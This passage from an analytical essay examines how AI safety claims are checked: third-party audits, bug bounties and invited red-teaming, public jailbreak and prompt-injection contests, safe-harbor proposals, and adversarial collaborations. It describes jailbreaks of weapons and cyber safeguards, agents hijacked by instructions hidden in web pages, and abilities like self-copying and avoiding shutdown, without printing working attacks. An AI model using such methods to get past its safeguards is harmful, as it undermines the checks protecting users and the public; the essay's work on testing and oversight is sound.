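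At the third level, the auditor would take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. It might compare the company's account of how it trained the assistant with records from its computers. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter, such as the company hiding a second, more dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that neither level is feasible yet and recommend research to change that. In the meantime, even a very good audit can't rule out that a company has lied about something important.

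The type of access would depend on the audit's scope and level. Auditors could examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company used computing power, and the minutes of decisions, and they could interview staff. To protect secrets, a company might show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises. AI tools might also analyze data that the auditors were not allowed to read. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full text.

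An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically if any assumption stops being true. METR's judgment about Anthropic's July models, for example, would lapse as soon as the company started using a more capable model.

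Their plan for keeping auditors honest has much in common with the Gujarat experiment. They recommend standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they review. People would have to wait for a time before moving between AI developers and auditors. A new body would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

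Many of the people who signed this proposal work for organizations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have an interest in creating demand for their services, though they also know the practical difficulties better than most. The summary of their plan does not go as far as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat, where factories had no say in who audited them. With so few qualified evaluators, a regulator might not be able to assign them at random, but it could still choose the evaluator itself.

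## Red-team programs and rewards for finding flaws

A developer can also offer strangers money to look for flaws. A red-team program is an organized effort to make a system fail, and a bug bounty is an offer to pay for each qualifying flaw that someone reports.

A reward gives a stake to people who had none. Suppose a graduate student values a week of work at $1,500 and has a 5 percent chance of defeating the imaginary chat assistant's safeguards in that time. A $25,000 reward is worth $1,250 in expectation, less than the week of work, but a $50,000 reward is worth $2,500. The university laboratory from the earlier example would still stay away, because its test costs more than either reward. Rewards of this size therefore attract people who can search cheaply. If 20 such students searched and only the first to succeed got paid, each one's expected share of the $50,000 would fall to about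 $1,600, so the program couldn't attract many more of them without raising the reward.

The searcher's motive hardly matters, because the developer can enter the student's prompts and see whether the assistant answers. Motive hardly matters in opposition to a European patent either.

### From permission to payment

Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 covers flaws in the company's code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with the models' outputs, which people can report by email. The program runs on HackerOne, a platform that handles bounties for many companies.

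Anthropic promises not to take legal action against testers who, in its own judgment, act in good faith. Testers must not exploit a flaw further than necessary to prove it exists, and their "sole purpose" must be to find flaws and report them to Anthropic. MedSec would have failed the second condition because it took its pacemaker findings to a short seller.

A report has to include a working demonstration that Anthropic can reproduce. The company acknowledges reports within three business days and promises to evaluate them promptly. For the flaws it covers, the policy gives outsiders something close to standing, because they can expect an answer. If two people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid.

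Flaws are harder to reproduce in AI than in ordinary software because a model may respond differently to the same input each time. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. An attack that worked one time in ten wouldn't qualify, yet a criminal who tried it on 20 users would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on flukes, but it excludes some flaws that would matter in a product with millions of users.

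Anthropic says it supports testers' right to publish, but its policy requires them to wait for its written confirmation first and sets no deadline for it. Until then, they may not tell any third party about the flaw. Read literally, this includes regulators, so a tester who told a regulator before getting confirmation could lose the promise of legal protection. Anthropic does let testers report similar flaws to other companies.

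### Invited testers

Developers tend to limit programs on the most dangerous subjects to invited researchers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that consistently gets past a model's protections across many topics. Participants tested an unreleased system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it made the program invite-only so that it could respond to researchers quickly.

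OpenAI has run similar programs on biological risks. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten set questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. It did not say in that announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

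OpenAI chooses the questions and the testers, and decides who has won. A tester who got a dangerous answer to a question outside the list would not qualify for the main reward. Testers also sign a confidentiality agreement, which in 2025 covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. Under those terms, a tester could not announce that they had defeated the safeguards, or publish examples to show that the questions were badly chosen.

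Companies also hire specialists directly. 10a Labs tested the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It spent 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware from an older model fitted with those safeguards, and failed. Other outside partners found a handful of successful jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would attack its defenses alongside its own staff.

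Invited testers can get access that would be dangerous to give everyone, such as a model with its safeguards removed. But the public depends on the developer to report what the testers find. These testers usually examine one safeguard at a time, unlike METR, which has reviewed the reasoning in whole sections of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Open bounties

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is open to more people than its biology program but excludes jailbreaks. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions such as bans. The last two categories protect the company more directly than they protect the public. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there is a specific fix.

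The rewards favor conventional security research over safety research. Quinn, writing for Digit, reports that the safety program paid up to $7,500 when it opened, while OpenAI's security bounty paid up to $100,000. By November, the company's top payment for an exceptional critical finding had reached $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A researcher with the skills for both would earn far more by looking for ways to break into OpenAI's systems than by looking for ways its agents might hurt users.

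Anthropic tested Fable 5 with a public and a private bounty. SC Media reports that the public one drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreaks and only two that worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more useful for legitimate purposes. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

The challenge that did the most damage to Anthropic came instead from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds competing models. They found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable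 5* (2026) explains that the company had to suspend both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic confirmed that the method worked but called it minor. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Rerunning the prompts was enough to show that the method worked, but not to measure how much danger it added.

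### How serious is a jailbreak?

After this dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and opened a HackerOne program for reports of jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The draft rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn the technique. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but can't lower it.

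A jailbreak scores zero if it gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools can do, however well it works. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This is reasonable for a single report, since blocking one model achieves little if a free one gives the same help. But if all developers' safeguards weakened together, each developer could rate its own failures as unimportant because attackers could use the others' models. A regulator would need to judge the combined danger separately.

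Developers also judge reports about their own products. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Both findings may be correct, but outsiders would have more reason to believe them if someone other than Anthropic had checked the records.

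### Public contests

In a public contest, people compete for prizes by attacking models in scenarios the organizer has prepared. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs one of the best-known contest platforms. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company launched its largest contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would come across, such as web pages.

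Gray Swan builds the simulated environments and enforces the rules, so the developers do not run the contest. But the developers pay for the prizes, and Gray Swan also works for several of them. The public contests use only models with safeguards in place, and contestants earn nothing for finding a problem that none of the scenarios covers. A person must supervise each AI agent in the contest, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

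A contest can produce evidence that other researchers can study. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, reports the results of a 2025 competition in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attacks, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. A developer that quoted only the success rate per attempt would make its agents sound much safer than they were.

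The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company looking for security experts would probably not have invited. About 15,000 people joined the platform's online community. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on agents now require more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to make them. Opening a program to anyone is less useful if only a few people can do the work, and Gray Swan has responded with training and exercises for beginners.

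### Testing without an invitation

Someone who tests a public model outside these programs may lose their account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) objected that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research. Testers could also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or a copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks. Researchers with connections at the companies could often do the research anyway, while thousands of others had to decide whether it was worth the risk.

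In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbor. A related paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposed that companies commit not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for it. The second commitment is important because a company can end a study by banning an account, without going to court.

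Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to create legal protection for testing and to extend the Defense Department's bounties for AI security flaws to unsafe behavior by models. Several companies had told them that they would not change their policies until the government required it. Klyman and colleagues answered the objection that more testing would be dangerous by saying that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This argument is more convincing for a flaw that a company can fix quickly than for one that yields instructions for making a weapon, because nobody can take the instructions back.

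*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects. A weakness in one company's model often exists in others, and a business that has built a product on the model may need a warning as much as the developer does. The proposal borrows from software security, where coordinating bodies have long sent reports to several manufacturers before publication.

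Companies have since adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic's bounty policy includes a safe harbor, OpenAI pays for some safety flaws that aren't conventional security bugs, and several companies are working on the shared severity scale. But Anthropic's safe harbor applies to research under a policy that excludes jailbreaks, so a tester who emails the company a jailbreak can't be certain of being covered. Anthropic also decides alone who acted in good faith, whereas a court could apply a safe harbor written into law even if the company disagreed.

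### Why developers keep the rules narrow

OpenAI excluded model safety problems from the security bounty it opened in 2023 because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code without affecting anything else, but Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report made Fable 5 refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic also thinks it's probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A company that paid generously for every minor jailbreak could spend a lot on reports that did little to make the public safer.

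Secrecy also has a practical purpose, since criminals can use a working attack if a tester publishes it before the developer has fixed the problem. The Frontier Model Forum says detailed documents about safeguards could help people get around them, and recommends giving assessors only the information they need.

These reasons justify delaying publication of the attack, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding how many people took part, how long they worked or how many succeeded. A developer could publish those figures, along with the number of reports it rejected and why, without telling anyone how to defeat a safeguard.

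### What a quiet program can't show

A red-team program may find nothing because it was too small. Suppose the chat assistant has a flaw that takes skilled attackers an average of 5,000 hours to find. A 1,000-hour program has about an 82 percent chance of missing it. If 1,000 people then each spend ten hours attacking the released product, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one of them finds it. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release.

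Anthropic's red-team results changed after it opened testing to the public. In the program that *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced in August 2024, 183 invited people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's weapons safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company opened a later version to the public for about a week. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it and that four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. Because the two versions differed, the comparison doesn't prove that the public was better at finding flaws, but the first program's failure to find a universal jailbreak was clearly poor evidence that the later version had none.

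The wording of a result also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If this refers to the top level of the company's draft scale, it leaves open whether anyone found a jailbreak at the next level down, "high".

### Flaws that nobody can demonstrate

All three kinds of program work best when a tester can show the developer a failure. Many challenges to safety claims can't be demonstrated this way. Suppose a statistician argues that the yearly chance of the chat assistant enabling a mass killing is closer to one in 100,000 than to one in ten million, because the company wrongly assumed that amateurs would work alone. The statistician has no prompt to submit and the developer can't test the claim by running the model, but the error might matter more than a dozen jailbreaks.

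The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case would have had the same difficulty. They objected that the safety case never defined "severe harm". This objection was easy to check, but it did not concern a failure of the model, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties have no category for it. Paying only for demonstrations may even draw skilled people away from examining a company's reasoning.

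A developer could extend its bounties to factual errors and missing steps in a published safety case, which a competent reader can verify from the text. Rewarding disagreement about a probability would be harder, because the developer and the challenger might both be reasonable and no experiment could settle the matter soon. They would first have to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

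## Adversarial collaboration between opposed researchers

In an adversarial collaboration, a developer and a critic who disagree about a safety claim would design a study together and agree in advance what each possible result would mean. This could help with disputes that a red-team program can't settle because nobody has a failure to demonstrate.

### How the procedure works

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) included a protocol for adversarial collaboration. The paper presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) credits the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had earlier tested their own dispute in a similar way with Edwin Locke's help.

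Each side first writes down what it expects to happen, which results would at least partly change its mind, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect. An arbiter, a colleague whom both sides trust, keeps these statements in case anyone later misremembers them. The two sides then agree on an experiment for which they predict different results. The arbiter settles arguments about the design, and collects and controls the data.

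Both sides accept from the start that one experiment probably won't settle the matter, so each may propose one more after seeing the results. Both sides and the arbiter sign the same article. If the two sides still disagree, each adds its own commentary, at a length fixed in advance. If one side refuses to cooperate after an unwelcome result, the arbiter can publish with the other side alone.

A committed critic still has strong reason to look for the weakest point in a developer's claim, but has to choose the test before seeing the data. The developer has equally strong reason to object to a test that favors the critic. The two sides fix the number of experiments in advance and the arbiter holds the results, so neither side can run several tests and report only the most favorable one.

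In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked three arbiters about their experience. The arbiters could see which methods each team would have chosen on its own, and how those choices would have led to confident but contradictory results.

### The Linda problem

In a famous experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described an outspoken woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

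In a later version, they asked people how many women like Linda would fit each description. Ralph Hertwig thought the wording caused the errors in that version, because "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list. He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that it would remove the error, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

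Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, gave each description to a separate group of students and asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit it. If the average estimate for feminist bank tellers was significantly higher than the estimate for bank tellers, the students had made the error.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average students per group | 108 | 96 | 40 |
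| "Bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both descriptions, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both descriptions, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment confirmed Kahneman's prediction. But both men had expected a third phrase, "bank tellers who are feminists", to remove the error, and it didn't. The students had also estimated how many of the 100 were high school teachers, and the researchers suspected that this extra question had affected the answers. Hertwig proposed dropping that question for the second experiment, and the error disappeared for the phrase "and are". Kahneman proposed a third experiment with five extra items, which students had to rank, and the error came back.

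Nobody had predicted this pattern. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes overcome it. They still disagreed about the reasons and wrote separate explanations. When Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in 2021, they found the error again with Linda but no support for Hertwig's explanation, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a summary of replications. With a second character, James, they found no error. The collaboration had narrowed the dispute, but an independent team was needed to show which of its findings would hold up.

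### Two theories of consciousness

The largest test of the method concerned how the brain produces conscious experience. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory hold that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself, and they place it mainly toward the back of the brain.

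*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a project by the Cogitate Consortium. Leading proponents of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed on criteria for passing and failing, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

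The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 102 with sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

The workspace camp predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 electrodes there showed this pattern in the planned analysis. The electrodes were probably sensitive enough to detect it, because many of them responded when a picture appeared, and electrodes elsewhere in the brain responded when one vanished. The prefrontal cortex carried information about whether people were seeing a face or an object, but none about which face or object it was.

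The integrated information camp predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture was shown. This prediction passed, although only 25 of 657 electrodes showed the effect. The camp also predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronized throughout, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. That failure is less certain because few electrodes were in the early visual areas.

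Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They gave each camp space to interpret the results and invited readers to weigh the evidence. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace supporters have also published their own reading of the data. In 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly to news coverage that had presented the theory as a leading one.

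Neither camp gave up its theory, but prominent supporters of both have joined another test. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice. The researchers set numerical thresholds in advance, including a Bayes factor of 10, which means the data must be ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

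The 2025 study tested where in the brain each camp expects to find consciousness but not the mathematics behind either theory, so supporters could change the location and keep the rest. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate collaboration on consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every side makes a prediction can lead researchers to peripheral questions. If the developer of the imaginary chat assistant lost a test of whether the assistant can teach laboratory skills, it could likewise keep its safety claim by saying that safety had depended on the filter all along. The two sides would need to agree beforehand which step of the safety case depends on the result.

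### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group consisted of experts in relevant fields. The skeptics were two such experts and nine "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions that would settle their disagreement.

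The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments.

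Neither misunderstanding nor different expectations for the next few years seems to explain the remaining gap. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and the researchers calculated that answering one of the best questions due to be settled by 2030 would close only about 5 percent of the gap. One such question was whether an evaluator like METR would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

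The groups disagreed more about the long run. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

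The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

This project could not run the kind of experiment that made the other two informative, because it concerned a catastrophe in 2100. Its recruitment may also have been biased, since staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the worried participants. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger tournament that rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments over four months, and there also neither side changed the other's views much.

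Written forecasts can still expose mistakes later. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to the tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to AI test results that then happened. The worried side had also underestimated near-term progress.

### Attempts in AI safety

The closest examples from 2025 and 2026 each lack part of the procedure. In April 2025, one group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly transforms the world, and another published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change. The *AI 2027* team first responded with a conventional rebuttal. This was the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued against six theses from *AI as Normal Technology*.

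That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Their joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides think that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate frontier models, and that developers should explain in detail why they consider their systems safe.

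The article doesn't report that either side persuaded the other. The *AI 2027* group had pushed back its estimates for AI that matches top humans at nearly everything by two to four years, but it attributed this to events and a better forecasting model. Opponents can also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have already overtaken that forecast.

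The two groups said they would keep working on measurements that could show which of them was right. Meanwhile, the *AI 2027* team has graded its own predictions, estimating in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In a full adversarial collaboration, an arbiter would have done the grading.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models in 2025, but each chose its own tests and neither had to name a result that would count against it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that developers design and run standard tests jointly, which would be closer to adversarial collaboration. METR and Anthropic have revised their documents after reading each other's arguments, but they did not agree on an experiment either.

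Vague terms are one obstacle to adversarial collaboration. *Research agenda interpretive debate*, a post on an online forum, argues that researchers have no settled definition of an AI model's "goal" or of "scheming", and that two teams could run the same experiment on a model's internal workings and get opposite results. Another obstacle is that AI research offers weak rewards for refuting published results, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which argues that every safety finding should remain provisional until hostile teams have tried to overturn it.

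### Failed predictions and unchanged minds

Isch and colleagues heard from 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favored their opponent. Five complained their opponent hadn't changed enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted complete defeat.

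Most participants nevertheless thought the research was better than their other work, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. These figures are probably too favorable, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. People who suspect their theory is weak may also avoid the method.

Researchers in adversarial collaborations do sometimes change their views. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. They used language models to sort out the rival claims and suggest experiments, which the researchers then refined. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused this change, but such tools might make these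 projects easier to set up.

More often, adversarial collaboration makes both sides' claims more modest. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested three rival ideas about politics and rigidity on 6,181 people. The effects were so small that broad claims about which political side is more rigid looked unjustified.

An adjudicator of safety claims could work with participants who refuse to change their minds. A regulator needs a record that the developer predicted one thing and something else happened, but it doesn't need the developer to admit being wrong.

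### Why a developer might refuse

Both sides have to consent to an adversarial collaboration, and a developer may have little reason to. Suppose it thinks it has a 25 percent chance of failing the agreed test. Failing would delay a release at a cost of $40 million, while passing would reassure customers and bring in $4 million. The developer's expected loss from taking part is $7 million, so it will refuse unless refusing would cost it more than $7 million.

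A regulator could discourage developers from refusing a fair test by treating an unexplained refusal as a gap in the safety case, since the developer has the burden of proof. Large customers could ask for the test before signing a contract. But a refusal doesn't prove that the claim is weak, because the critic may have proposed an unfair test or one that would expose trade secrets. An arbiter who held the confidential material would reduce the concern about trade secrets.

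The two sides could also agree on a milder penalty. If failure meant adding a $10 million safeguard instead of delaying the release, the developer would expect to gain $500,000 by taking part. But if the safeguard didn't work, the public would have been better off with the delay.

Adversarial collaboration is also slow. The Cogitate Consortium published its protocol in February 2023 and its results in April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants finished in eight weeks, but the report came out about ten months later. A developer that must decide within weeks whether to release a model can't wait that long, and it might have replaced the model by the time the results appeared. The method is better suited to questions that recur with every new model, such as whether an exam can measure how much an AI assistant would help a beginner in a laboratory.

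### A protocol for the chat assistant

The developer of the imaginary chat assistant and the laboratory instructor disagree about whether the assistant's low score on the virology exam shows that it can't teach amateurs laboratory skills. They could test this with a harmless virus that infects only bacteria. The arbiter, perhaps the UK AI Security Institute, would recruit 300 adults with no laboratory training and give each a week in a supervised teaching laboratory. All of them could search the internet, and a random half could also use the assistant. The filter would stay off because the dispute is about whether the assistant can teach these skills, not whether the filter would block the questions.

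Both sides expect about 10 percent of people without the assistant to succeed. The developer predicts that the assistant will raise this to 15 percent at most, and the instructor predicts at least 30 percent. They set the threshold at a difference of 12 percentage points, or 18 more successes among the 150 people with the assistant than among the 150 without it. If the true effect matches either side's prediction, that side has less than a 5 percent chance of losing through bad luck.

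If the difference reaches the threshold, the developer must remove the claim about laboratory skill from its safety case and show that the filter is enough without it. If it doesn't, the instructor publicly withdraws the objection for this version of the assistant. Each side may then propose one more experiment. The developer might argue that a supervised laboratory is easier to work in than a garage, and the instructor might argue that a real attacker would have more than a week.

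The arbiter publishes the results even if one side pulls out. The experiment would provide little evidence about whether the yearly chance of a mass killing is below one in ten million, because that chance also depends on how many people would try. The first round might take several months, most of it spent agreeing on the design. The arbiter could repeat the same test on the next model in a few weeks if both sides had agreed to that before anyone knew how the model would perform.

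## How challenges are screened, funded and decided

In an adversarial collaboration, the developer has agreed to work with the critic. But if anyone may challenge an AI safety claim, most challenges will arrive uninvited, and someone has to decide quickly which deserve a full review. A standing test screens challenges by who filed them. An adjudicator can instead screen them by their content, or make careless filings expensive.

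### Alternatives to a standing test

The most useful tool is probably a requirement to provide specific evidence, like the one American nuclear regulators impose on people who object to a reactor. This screens out form letters and general complaints about AI. It may also screen out a challenge from a nurse who saw the imaginary chat assistant explain how to grow a dangerous virus but didn't save the conversation. In that case, the adjudicator could ask the developer to search its records for the conversation so that the challenge can proceed.

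The rules could also require challengers to disclose who is funding them and whether they have bet on the developer's share price. Having to report every trade until the adjudicator decided would make it harder for a short seller to spread a false alarm and buy back the shares within hours. But disclosure could deter a business that depends on the developer's model from bringing a challenge, unless only the adjudicator learned its name.

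A $1,000 filing fee would discourage a campaign group from filing thousands of copies of the same complaint, but not a rival company that expects to gain $60 million from each month of delaying a competitor's release. If the rival sees a 10 percent chance of causing a one-month delay, it expects to gain $6 million, so even a bond it was certain to forfeit would have to exceed that amount to deter it. Hardly anyone else could afford such a bond. One solution is to charge most challengers little or nothing and require a large bond only from companies that ask the adjudicator to stop a competitor's release.

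The adjudicator could also make people who file in bad faith pay the costs they caused. In July 2026 Massachusetts opened a program that helps outsiders pay to take part in cases about electricity and gas companies. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono et al., 2026) reports that an official there can end a group's grant or refuse its later applications if it has a history of bad faith, such as repeatedly obstructing proceedings. Penalties like these deter people who invent evidence, but they may also deter honest researchers who worry that an official will mistake an error for a lie. A challenger should therefore have to pay only if they knew the challenge was false or didn't care whether it was true.

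Merging duplicate objections saves the adjudicator from answering the same one many times, but a clerk might merge two objections that only look alike. Suppose one person says that the virology exam can't measure coaching, and another says that the testers cut off the assistant's answers after 100 words. Both criticize the exam, but anyone with the questions could check the second objection in a day. Each challenger should be able to confirm that the merged version includes their argument.

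A deadline would stop a rival from saving its challenge for the day before a release, as some drug companies seem to do with petitions against generics. It would also shut out a doctor who finds a flaw after using the assistant for six months, unless the rule allowed late challenges based on new evidence.

### When open filing is worth the cost

A hypothetical example shows how much a screen can matter. Suppose interested parties file 100 challenges in a year, of which 10 percent are valid, and disinterested people file 10, of which 40 percent are valid. Each valid challenge identifies a different flaw. A full review costs one unit, say $50,000, and exposing a real flaw is worth 20 units.

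If only interested parties may file, the adjudicator spends 100 units to expose ten flaws worth 200, for a net gain of 100. If only disinterested people may file, it spends 10 units to expose four flaws worth 80, for a net gain of 70. Letting anyone file yields both gains, for a total of 170.

Now suppose a clerk first spends 0.1 units on each filing, rejecting 70 percent of the invalid ones and 10 percent of the valid ones. Screening 110 filings takes 11 units. On average, 28.8 invalid filings and 12.6 valid ones get through, so full reviews take another 41.4 units. The flaws exposed are worth 252 units, and the net gain rises to 199.6.

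If a flaw is worth only 5 units, the results are very different:

| Who may file | Net gain if a flaw is worth 20 | Net gain if a flaw is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interested parties only | 100 | −50 |
| Disinterested people only | 70 | 10 |
| Anyone | 170 | −40 |
| Anyone, with a first screen | 199.6 | 10.6 |

Without a screen, a group's filings are worth reviewing only if the share that are valid times the value of a valid finding exceeds the cost of a review. For interested parties, this requires a valid finding to be worth more than 10 units, and for disinterested people, more than 2.5. The screen lowers the threshold for interested parties to about 5.1 units, so at a value of 5 their filings still produce a small loss. The adjudicator would do slightly better, with a gain of 11.6, by accepting filings only from disinterested people and screening them.

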